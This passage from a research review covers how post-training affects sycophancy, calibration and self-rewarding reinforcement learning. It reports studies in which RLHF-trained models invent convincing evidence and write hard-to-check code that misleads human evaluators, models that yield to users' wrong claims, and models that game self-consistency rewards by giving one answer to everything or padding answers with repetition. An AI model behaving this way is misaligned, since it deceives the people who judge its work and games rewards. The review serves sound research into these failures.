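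- In the OLMo-2 family, the 7-billion-parameter model gives way more often than the 32-billion one (46% against 27%). Preferring the smaller model's answers raised the trained model's rate to 17.9%, while preferring the larger model's left it at 11.9%. This fits a transfer of sycophancy.
- In the Qwen3 family, the 4-billion model gives way slightly more often than the 14-billion one (6.7% against 5.3%). Preferring the larger model's answers nevertheless raised the rate to 24.5%, and preferring the smaller model's lowered it to 6.6%. Here the trained model followed size.

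The contrast may therefore transmit something that accompanies ability, among other things. The experiment with reversed labels has a similar complication. Training towards the weakest writer cut MMLU accuracy from about 56% to 39%, partly because the model became wordy and ran out of space before answering. That model also gave way 82% of the time when the user named a wrong answer, so reversing the labels had not made it generally resistant.

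Six other methods of training on preferred and rejected answers produced sycophancy rates at least as high as that of the official DPO checkpoint. The researchers also tried filtering the data by scoring each pair on how closely it matched the change in the model's behaviour. This method had worked against a different fault, but removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy. When they trained on random subsets, the rate rose from 14% with 10,000 pairs to 27% with 50,000 and 33% with 100,000. Each pair therefore seems to contribute a little, which would explain why filtering is difficult. Blank and colleagues suggest taking preferred and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy, which in practice could mean choosing among answers from a large pool.

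### Is the sycophancy in the SFT data?

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data, but reached a different conclusion. They compared each model's internal activations when it gave an agreeing and a disagreeing answer to the same opinion question, and used the average difference as a direction associated with sycophancy. Adding this direction to the activations roughly doubled sycophancy scores on 20 test prompts for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, but barely changed OLMo 3's. They then measured how strongly each training example activated the direction.

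SFT and preference examples scored about equally on average, but there were many more SFT examples. In each model family, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT. But for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the top dataset consists of maths problems about invented people, such as a farmer weighing his cows, which contain no user opinion to agree with. The researchers note that high-scoring examples tend to include named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly reflect tone.

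Average scores also don't measure the difference between two answers, which is what preference training learns from. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones. The Qwen3 pairs show that a consistent difference can change a model a great deal even when neither set of answers looks sycophantic. Counting examples therefore can't establish that SFT contributes more.

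### A late rise during RLVR

OLMo 3's agreement with opinions increased most during RLVR, after preference training had ended. It rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, a gain of 11.7 points, compared with 8.0 from SFT and 2.2 from DPO. On political questions, it rose from 75% to 93%. Yang and colleagues discarded replies that took no clear side, but the number they kept hardly varied between checkpoints, so the discarded replies are unlikely to explain the rise.

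RLVR did not have this effect everywhere. Tülu 3's opinion score rose by only 1.5 points, though it was already so high that it had little room to rise. When the user simply objected, OLMo 3 capitulated about as often as it had after DPO, and Tülu 3 capitulated slightly less often. But on maths questions, where the user named a wrong answer, OLMo 3's capitulation rate rose from 54% to 61%.

There is no obvious reason why rewarding correct answers would make a model agree with a user's politics. The cause may be the prompts used in OLMo 3's RLVR stage, or drift in behaviour that the reward doesn't constrain, since that stage has no KL penalty. Nobody has varied these separately. Yang and colleagues couldn't examine the training answers because developers release only the prompts and rewards for this stage.

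### From small open models to large assistants

The models that all three groups followed through training have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Experiments at this size can show that a mechanism exists. The experiment with reversed labels shows that preference data can greatly raise or lower capitulation, and Tülu 3 shows that preference training need not raise it. Neither measures how much any one stage contributes to sycophancy in a commercial assistant.

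Some of the measurements hold for larger models. Yao and colleagues repeated their tests of claims in the prompt on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion. The claims swayed larger models no less than smaller ones, and post-training still made the models much harder to sway. Larger models gave relatively more weight to the professor's claims and less to the user's. The researchers report no tests at these sizes of pushback after an answer, and their method does not cover models that reason before answering.

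Among released models, size has no consistent effect on capitulation. In Blank and colleagues' tests with bare objections, the sycophancy rate of Llama models rose from 24% at 1 billion parameters to 45% at 8 billion, while that of OLMo-2 models fell between 7 and 32 billion.

Studying small open models may also make SFT look more important than it is, because many of the SFT examples for these models came from larger assistants that had already had preference training. A company training a leading model has no stronger assistant to copy, and it may add rewards based on feedback from its own users, which none of these open recipes include.

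## Does training on preferences make models overconfident and their errors harder to spot?

Preference training may also change how confident a model is when no user has offered an opinion. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trace this suspicion to Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023). Both found that models trained with RLHF tended to be overconfident, possibly because the training sharpens their output probabilities. GPT-4 had been well calibrated before RLHF. Tian and colleagues (2023) then looked for prompts that would get better-calibrated statements of confidence from RLHF-trained models.

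### Confidence before and after post-training

Later studies of open models found the same loss of calibration. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared seven base models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families with their released assistants on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy changed by at most 3 percentage points, but ECE rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66. On GPQA, another difficult benchmark, the average confidence of the Gemma models rose from about 40% to over 90%.

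In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) tested three pairs of models on three easier benchmarks. ECE calculated from the models' probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, though usually by less. Qwen2.5-7B appears in both studies, and its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.21 on MMLU and from 0.06 to 0.45 on MMLU-Pro. Most of this difference is due to the difficulty of the questions. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the ECE of a model that is always overconfident can't exceed its error rate. The Qwen assistant got 28% of the MMLU questions and 57% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong, so its ECE was between three quarters and four fifths of the maximum on both.

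Models' stated confidence also rose in all nine comparisons, but its ECE fell in six of them because the base models often stated too little confidence. Llama 3.1 8B answered 82% of grade-school science questions correctly both before and after post-training, while its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%. It therefore went from 33 points underconfident to 8 points overconfident. On MMLU, the same model went from 16 points underconfident to 23 points overconfident. On a test of common sense, the Qwen assistant was right 82.5% of the time. The probabilities it assigned were overconfident, with nearly all the probability on one option, but its stated confidence was too low, averaging 39%.

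These comparisons can't show that preference training is responsible, because they cover all of post-training. SFT alone can have a similar effect. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of example answers, raised ECE on Afrikaans exam questions from 0.23 to 0.44 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.13 for Mistral 7B, but hardly changed it for Gemma 2 2B. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave some probability for tokens other than the one in the example, brought Llama's ECE down to 0.11 or less. All these models got fewer than one question in five right, so the size of the effect may differ on questions they can answer.

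### Why optimisation raises confidence

Preference training could make a model overconfident even if raters cared only about accuracy. Suppose that, on a group of questions, a model gives its first choice a probability of 70% and one alternative 30%, and the first choice is right on 70% of them, so the model is calibrated. Suppose also that raters know the truth and score a correct answer 1 point higher than a wrong one.

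The model can't tell which of these questions it has wrong, so training changes its probabilities in the same way on all of them. The first choice earns 0.7 points on average and the alternative 0.3, a lead of 0.4. By the closed form given earlier, the new odds of the first choice are

(0.7 / 0.3) · e^(0.4·β).

| β | Confidence in the first choice | First choice is right | A sampled answer is right |
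|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 1 | 78% | 70% | 61% |
| 5 | 95% | 70% | 68% |
| 10 | 99% | 70% | 70% |

The model gives more correct answers because it now almost always picks the more likely one, but it has gained no new information about which answers are true. On three questions in ten, it gives the true answer a probability of 1%, which the pretraining loss would penalise heavily. The reward contains no such penalty, so only the KL term limits the shift towards extreme probabilities. Rewards based on an answer key encourage the same shift.

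Whatever raters prefer, stronger optimisation eventually puts nearly all the probability on the answer with the highest average score. This need not harm calibration. An underconfident model would at first become better calibrated, and rewarding an answer the model considers unlikely would at first make its probabilities more even. But the models in these studies started out well calibrated, and Yao and colleagues' finding that post-trained models hold their answers more firmly also fits this account.

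Much of the damage can be reversed without further training. Hu and colleagues merged each base model with its assistant by interpolating between their parameters. With 70% of the weight on the assistant, a merged Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.0% on GPQA, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the assistant. Its expected calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the assistant. Choosing the best of several merges may explain part of the small gain in accuracy, but the improvement in calibration is too large to be explained that way. However, merged models with a larger share of the base model follow instructions less well and produce more toxic text.

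### Do reward models favour stated confidence?

Reward models that favor confident answers would add to this effect. Leng and colleagues tested for this bias using RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They appended a random confidence score to each answer, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher.

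The reward models preferred high confidence even on answers that the benchmark marks as worse, though that preference may be reasonable for good answers. When the better answer had a low confidence number and the worse one had a high number, the reward models chose the worse answer far more often than they did without the numbers. A language model trained with DPO, which can also score answers, showed the same bias.

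The test doesn't show where the bias comes from. Preference datasets seldom contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models must have generalised from something else, perhaps raters' choices between assertive and hesitant wording.

To see whether the bias affects training, Leng and colleagues started from an SFT version of Llama 3 8B and trained it in several ways with PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm. The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the models answered without reasoning first. The implied confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which equals the average stated confidence if the model was overconfident throughout. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the stated confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

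| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.21 | 93% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 | 94% | 0.58 |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 0.22 | 100% | 0.51 |
| The same prompts, corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.12 | 89% | 0.56 |
| The same prompts, corrected reward calculation | 77.0% | 0.05 | 82% | 0.58 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but for Llama it lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of twelve comparisons. Llama already stated nearly full confidence after supervised fine-tuning, so PPO could raise its confidence only a little, and accuracy improved more than confidence did. For Mistral 7B, ECE rose slightly in most comparisons.

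The bias did much more damage when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the model to state its confidence. The reward model could then reward the number directly, and Llama learned to state almost complete certainty about everything. Replacing the reward model with a corrected version, while keeping the starting model and prompts the same, cut ECE from 0.22 to 0.12. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias can cause overconfident statements.

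To correct the reward model, Leng and colleagues trained it further on pairs with confidence scores attached:

loss = average of −log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high)).

This teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one. The other correction leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation:

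reward = r + 2 · (r − average r) · (s − 0.5).

Here r is the score of the answer with its confidence statement removed, the average is a running average over earlier answers, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%.

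Neither correction needs an answer key, but both rely on a high score as a sign that the answer is right. The corrected calculation also gives the model no incentive to state intermediate confidence. The reward changes linearly with the stated confidence s, so it is highest at complete certainty when the expected score is above average and at zero confidence otherwise. Only the KL penalty and incomplete training keep the model from these extremes.

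On CommonsenseQA, the corrected calculation reduced ECE from 0.17 under ordinary PPO to 0.05, but AUC stayed at 0.58. The model became less confident without getting better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A version of the correction for DPO improved both measures on maths problems that Mistral reasoned through first, raising AUC from 0.53 to 0.72 and cutting ECE from 0.42 to 0.19. Part of the fall in ECE came from the extra training data, since ordinary DPO on the same data reduced it to 0.35.

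### Do persuasive answers hide errors from people?

If raters often overlook errors in confident answers, a reward model trained on their choices may not learn to penalise those errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked people to judge generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness distorted the judges' reports of errors, and people preferred the more assertive answers. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. The paper found only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

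In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether each one worked. The students could run the programs and write their own tests.

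The researchers used two reward models for the story questions. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments about such stories, and the other was based on general user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Programs earned a reward if they passed the two easiest tests for the problem, which approximates how the students checked them.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
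|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the readers' error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so neither group was trying less hard.

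The trained model invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Its arguments also contradicted themselves less often. The coding model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so students relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

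### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these experiments and found a serious problem with the story questions. The reward models never received the story, and the model in training received only the beginning, because the code cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore usually could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

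They reran the experiment with the general reward, giving both models the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance. Access to the story therefore explains most of the improvement. However, accuracy didn't fall in that version either, so the shortened stories alone don't explain why the original training failed.

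The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work had not seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentioned the restriction. Their own work is also limited, because they reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They found a milder flaw in the programming task, where the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

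The critique narrows what Wen and colleagues' experiment can show about RLHF, though it doesn't change how often their evaluators were wrong. The experiment shows that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when neither it nor the reward model can check the answer. It gives little reason to expect the same result when both have the information they need. Developers may still face similar conditions on difficult questions, where raters lack the time or expertise to find the truth.

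### Longer answers and more accurate ones

Preference training can also increase the number of false statements by rewarding longer answers. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which training on a reward model learned from upvotes on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, produced longer answers of lower quality. A longer answer is more likely to contain an error even if each statement is as reliable as before. If 5% of a model's statements are false and errors are independent, an answer with 10 statements has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 30 statements has a 79% chance.

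In other cases, preference training reduced falsehoods. Leng and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, to test a Mistral 7B model before and after DPO. DPO raised accuracy from 57% to 62% when the model answered directly, and from 54% to 60% when it reasoned first. ECE fell by about 4 points in both cases. Ordinary PPO raised Llama 3's accuracy on the same test from 41% to 47% for direct answers, but lowered it by less than a point when the model reasoned first.

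These gains are plausible, because raters usually prefer a correct answer when they can recognise one. They also fit Kalai and colleagues' observation that later training removes some popular misconceptions. But choosing the true statement from a list is a limited test of hallucination, because it doesn't show what a model writes when it lacks the answer. A model could therefore do better on misconceptions and still invent more details in long answers.

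### Does rewarding sycophancy damage calibration?

Sycophancy and overconfidence might be linked, because a model that learns to endorse users' mistakes might also assign those mistakes higher probabilities. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this by rewarding sycophancy directly. In each training prompt, a user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question. Qwen3-8B earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting the user, and earned 0.2 for a reply that did neither. It could also earn up to 0.5 points for words such as "definitely".

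After 750 training steps, expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the starting model and 0.099 for a version fine-tuned on correct answers. If training had no effect, a difference from the starting model at least this large would occur 38% of the time (p = 0.38). This result is not evidence of the collapse described in the paper's title.

The result also isn't evidence that sycophancy leaves calibration intact, because given the uncertainty in the two ECE values, the true change could be anything from an improvement of about 3 points to a worsening of about 4. Sahoo estimates that reliably detecting a change as small as the one observed would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The result does make a very large effect from this particular training unlikely. For comparison, Proskurina and colleagues found that post-training raised Qwen2.5-7B's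 ECE on MMLU by 17 points.

A more basic problem is that Sahoo does not report how sycophantic the model became. Before training, the model corrected the user in two of three sampled conversations, and Sahoo believes it resisted the reward. It could also have raised its score just by no longer contradicting users. The scoring program searched for particular words, so even "It isn't Sydney, it's Canberra" would have earned the full point for agreement, because it contains the user's wrong answer and none of the listed words of disagreement.

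A larger effect would also have been hard to interpret, because the reward for confident wording could have caused it even without sycophancy. Sahoo calls the starting model pretrained but attributes its resistance to instruction tuning, so the model may have lost some calibration before the experiment. A better test would start from a base model, reward agreement and confident wording separately, and check that the model had become sycophantic before measuring its calibration.

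## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

Self-consistency training treats the answer a model gives most often as correct and rewards the model for giving it again, without using raters or an answer key. This can only help if the model's most common answers are usually correct. A popular question-answering method that involves no training relies on the same assumption.

### From a vote to a reward

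Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed that method and called it self-consistency. The model answers a question several times, reasoning afresh each time, and the most common final answer is selected. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right, the most common answer among 64 samples is right about 93% of the time even if all the wrong samples agree with one another, and more often if they don't.

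Voting is less useful when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in 40% of samples and the right answer in 35%. In a vote of 64 samples, the wrong answer wins about 65% of the time, the right answer wins about 30% of the time, and the rest are ties.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the results of its own votes. For each question, the model writes 32 answers, and the most common one becomes the label for the self-consistency reward. After each update, the updated model votes on the next batch of questions. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), Zuo and colleagues' method described earlier, uses the same reward. It is called "test-time" because it trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers.

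An earlier method, self-consistency preference optimisation (Prasad and colleagues, 2024), replaced human preferences with agreement among samples and trained with DPO, according to *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025). Shafayat and colleagues write that such methods usually stopped after one or a few rounds, whereas reinforcement learning can repeat the vote hundreds of times. In all of these methods, each vote counts answers to a single prompt, so it doesn't test whether the model answers a reworded question the same way.

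### Two questions, one right and one wrong

The closed form given earlier also applies to this reward, and a larger β again means harder optimisation. With β set to 2, training multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^β = e², or about 7.4, and lowers the probabilities of the other answers in proportion. The table applies this to the two questions above, assuming that the leading answer wins the vote.

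| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1: right answer (leads) | 60% | 92% |
| Question 1: all others | 40% | 8% |
| Question 2: wrong answer (leads) | 40% | 83% |
| Question 2: right answer | 35% | 10% |
| Question 2: all others | 25% | 7% |

Average accuracy rises from 47.5% to 51%, but the model now almost never gives the right answer to the second question, and further samples will seldom recover it. A developer who looks only at the average would miss this loss. The model is also no longer calibrated. Its leading answers had an average probability of 50% before training, which matched the one out of two that was right. Training raises that average to 87%, but still only one of the two is right.

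He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use the same formula, except that their β is the weight of the KL penalty, which is the inverse of the β used here, so this example has a β of 0.5 in their notation. The formula gives the best possible outcome for a fixed label, and a single training step goes only part of the way there. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that if the leading answer never changes and every step makes some progress, its share approaches 100%, which they call sharpening. In the example, the model would end up right every time on the first question and never on the second, an average of 50%. The starting model would have had the same accuracy by voting with a very large number of samples. For each question taken separately, then, the training removes the need for the vote but adds no knowledge about which answers are true. The highest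 accuracy it can reach depends on how often the model's most confident answer is correct.

To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model on single maths problems, with 1,024 samples per step. On the four problems they followed, the leading answer started with only 7 to 15% of the samples, since the "majority" in these methods is often just the largest of many small groups. After 50 steps, that answer had more than 98%.

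In another experiment, a separate copy of the model was trained on each of 25 problems, with a related reward for high-probability answers. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its most likely answer was correct. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

### How close does it come to true labels?

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, and Yu and colleagues both compared training on the vote with training on true labels, using the same model and questions within each study. Both used DAPO, about 17,000 competition maths problems, though Yu and colleagues used only the 14,000 in English. The table gives each study's average accuracy over six benchmarks, but the two sets of benchmarks differ.

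| Starting model | Source | Untrained | Majority vote | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Tan and colleagues | 25.7% | 33.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Yu and colleagues | 38.0% | 42.2% | 51.4% |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | Yu and colleagues | 14.2% | 30.6% | 39.6% |

In these comparisons, training on the vote gave between a third and two thirds of the improvement that training on true labels gave. (Yu and colleagues report an average of 19.2% for the untrained OctoThinker model, but their six scores average 14.2%.)

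Shafayat and colleagues got better results on easier material. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset and, separately, on 919 past problems from the AIME, an American school competition. On three sets of competition problems left out of training, training with the vote reached roughly the same peak accuracy as training with true labels. On the harder DAPO problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true labels, but it peaked at 75% of the accuracy eventually reached with them. That peak was about double the starting accuracy, so the vote produced roughly 60% of the gain from true labels, much as in the other two studies.

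Tan and colleagues' results also show the loss of right answers that the second question illustrates. They measured the share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once in eight attempts. This share was 54.8% for the untrained model and 55.5% after training on true labels, but it fell to 47.1% after training on the vote, even though average accuracy rose by 7 points. The model had become more reliable on questions it could often answer, but it no longer found the right answer to some others at all.

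Confident errors do the most damage. When the vote picks a wrong answer, samples giving that answer earn a point they don't deserve, and samples giving the right answer miss a point they do deserve. On the second question, the 40% of samples that give the winning wrong answer and the 35% that give the right one all get the wrong reward, for a total of 75%. After the update in the table, the total would be 93%, nearly all of it from rewarding wrong answers. In real training runs, Tan and colleagues found that errors in the reward accumulated and that undeserved rewards made up a growing share of them.

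To test which kind of reward error does more harm, researchers trained a small model on synthetic arithmetic and deliberately corrupted the true rewards. Rewarding wrong answers was more harmful than failing to reward right ones, even when the total error was the same. Above a certain amount of error, training collapsed.

### Sudden collapse

Shafayat and colleagues' model kept improving slowly on DAPO when trained with true labels. When it was trained with the vote instead, its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply just as agreement among its samples jumped. Its KL divergence from the starting model also shot up. The researchers read its responses and found essentially random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question.

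A model that answers "1" to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward. Solving the problems is harder and cannot earn more.

He and colleagues' theorem doesn't predict this collapse. If the model settled on whichever answer was most common at the start for each question, accuracy would level off near the starting model's voting accuracy, not fall towards zero. The theorem's assumption that the most common answers never change must therefore fail during collapse. He and colleagues tested that assumption by training on one problem at a time, where no other questions could interfere. In ordinary training, the model uses one set of parameters to answer thousands of questions, so an update that makes its samples agree on one question can also change its answers to the rest. Sharpening explains why individual errors become fixed, but the collapse to a single answer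 also requires this interference between questions.

He and colleagues did reproduce the rise and fall, though, with five rewards of this kind and many settings. In their main experiments, which used the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps under even the most stable settings. Adding a KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Taking more votes brought it on sooner. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per question and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for the whole pass through the data with 8 or fewer. A larger vote identifies the leading answer more reliably, but that also pushes the model more strongly towards it.

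The number of training questions mattered too. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, while training on 512 or more did. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model soon agrees with itself on every question, so all samples earn the same reward and it has nothing left to learn from. In their account, a large set keeps supplying questions on which the samples disagree, and giving one answer to everything becomes an easy way to make them agree. This would explain why TTRL, which trains on small test sets, is fairly safe from collapse. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Shafayat and colleagues' model came to give a consistent answer to nearly every problem without losing accuracy. However, training had only a small benefit over taking a vote among the untrained model's answers.

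### Predicting when collapse comes

How long a model can train on its own agreement before it collapses depends heavily on the model. He et al. define the "model collapse step" as the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those based on true labels. They measured this step for seven base models and compared it with how much each model improved on AIME 2024 when trained on true labels.

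| Base model | Collapse step under the vote | Gain from true labels |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 34 | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 40 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 160 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 221 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 245 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 280 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 383 | 17.1 |

The two orderings match, apart from one tie. He and colleagues conclude that a later collapse indicates that a model's confidence is a better guide to correctness. They propose using the measure to choose a model for RLVR, since it took less than a fifth of the tokens that full training on true labels did. But the study covered only seven models, five of them from the Qwen family, so the pattern may largely reflect what Qwen models learned in pretraining.

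They also claim that the measure can be computed without true answers, but their definition depends on whether a reward is correct, and checking that requires true answers. The jump in agreement that Shafayat and colleagues saw at collapse can be detected without labels and might be used as the measure instead.

SFT on reasoning examples before training on the vote can also help. A Qwen2.5 model prepared this way still received correct rewards for over 80% of its samples at the end of training that made its base model collapse. In the Llama family, SFT only postponed the collapse.

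### Rewards for low entropy and high confidence

Other methods skip the vote and reward the probabilities that the model assigns to its own text. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a reward for low entropy is a reward for being decided. Three of the rewards that He and colleagues tested are

probability reward = p(answer text),

average log-probability reward = (1 / number of tokens) · log p(answer text),

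low-entropy reward = −(average entropy of the next-token distribution).

All of these rewards make likely answers more likely, but they fail in different ways. One reward is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer gets a reward of 0.35 and a 100-token answer gets almost zero. Models trained on this reward gave shorter and shorter answers.

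Averaging removes the penalty for length, but it also lets the model raise its reward by adding predictable text. Suppose an answer has ten tokens with a probability of 50% each. Its average log-probability is −0.69. If the model adds 90 repetitive tokens with a probability of 99% each, the average improves to −0.08, although the answer is no better. He et al. found that models trained on the second and third rewards filled their answers with repetition.

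A fourth reward, self-certainty, measures how far each next-token distribution lies from a uniform one. It declined slowly, as majority voting did.

Tan and colleagues also tested a softer reward than the plain vote, equal to the share of samples that agree with an answer. On the second question above, the leading wrong answer would then earn 0.40 and the right one 0.35. Suppose five other answers share the remaining 25% equally. At the same optimisation strength as before, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(2 × reward) and then rescales the total to 100%, the wrong answer goes to 48% and the right one to 38%, instead of 83% and 10%. Tan and colleagues prove that the softer reward is closer to the true reward than the plain vote is whenever the vote is wrong and the right answer is at least as common as any other losing answer. But it produced worse results than the plain vote.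 Average accuracy reached 27.1%, and the share of questions with a right answer in eight attempts fell to 31.6%. The softer reward still favoured the most common answer, and being closer to the true reward on a single update evidently did not make up for that over hundreds of updates.

### Attempts to prevent collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so true answers for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to find the right moment.
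- They took the votes once, from the untrained model, and kept those labels throughout. A model that gives one answer to everything then fails to match most of the labels, so the loophole closes. Training was stable and about as good as with fresh votes.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, judged either by true accuracy or by how large the winning share of the vote was. This prevented collapse for three passes through the data, and accuracy came close to that of true labels on the full set.

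Yu and colleagues found that the last two remedies helped less on the Qwen3 model in the earlier table. Fixed labels gave 43.1% and easy problems 42.8%, compared with 42.2% for TTRL and 51.4% for true labels. Fixed labels also keep all the starting model's confident mistakes, and choosing problems with large winning shares removes the questions the model has most to learn from.

RESTRAIN, the method of Yu and colleagues, uses every sampled answer instead of only the most common one. It treats each distinct answer in turn as the label, calculates the resulting update, and adds up the updates, giving more weight to more common answers. On the second question, a plain vote gives samples with the leading wrong answer an advantage (the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread) of +1.22, and samples with the right answer −0.82. With weights proportional to the votes, and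 the remaining 25% again split among five answers, the totals become +0.18 and +0.09. The right answer now becomes more likely too, although less so than the wrong one.

RESTRAIN also treats all 16 samples as wrong, and makes them less likely, if fewer than 3 of them agree. It makes smaller updates for questions on which the untrained model's answers seldom agreed.

RESTRAIN reached 51.0% with Qwen3, 0.4 points below training on true labels, and 35.8% with OctoThinker, 3.8 points below. When Yu and colleagues removed the weighting of minority answers, the Qwen3 model collapsed to 37.5%, slightly worse than without any training. Giving every answer equal weight caused an even earlier collapse, because rare answers are usually wrong.

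The gap of 0.4 points, however, understates how far RESTRAIN trailed in maths, the subject of the training data. On the four maths benchmarks, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1%, while the model trained on true labels averaged 49.0%. RESTRAIN narrowed the gap on two science benchmarks, mainly by scoring 80.9% against 73.7% on the science part of MMLU. Yu and colleagues suspect that true labels made the model overfit to maths, but they did not test this.

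Tan and colleagues address this by having two models vote together, since a confident mistake is less likely to win if the second model doesn't share it. They also blend hard and soft rewards, then merge the two models into one. This method scored 37.5%, close to the 38.9% from true labels. It also lost fewer right answers, and 52.8% of questions still got at least one correct answer in eight attempts.

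He and colleagues instead recommend tasks where checking is easier than solving. They asked small Qwen3 models to check their own solutions to a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model at first exploited its own weak checking, but the rewards then became more accurate and real performance kept rising. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions, so this method also depends on what the model can already do.

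### Would any reward have helped?

A more basic objection is that some models may improve whatever the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) claims that certain models get better at maths even when the rewards are random. If so, an improvement over the untrained model doesn't show that the model learned anything from the vote about which answers are right.
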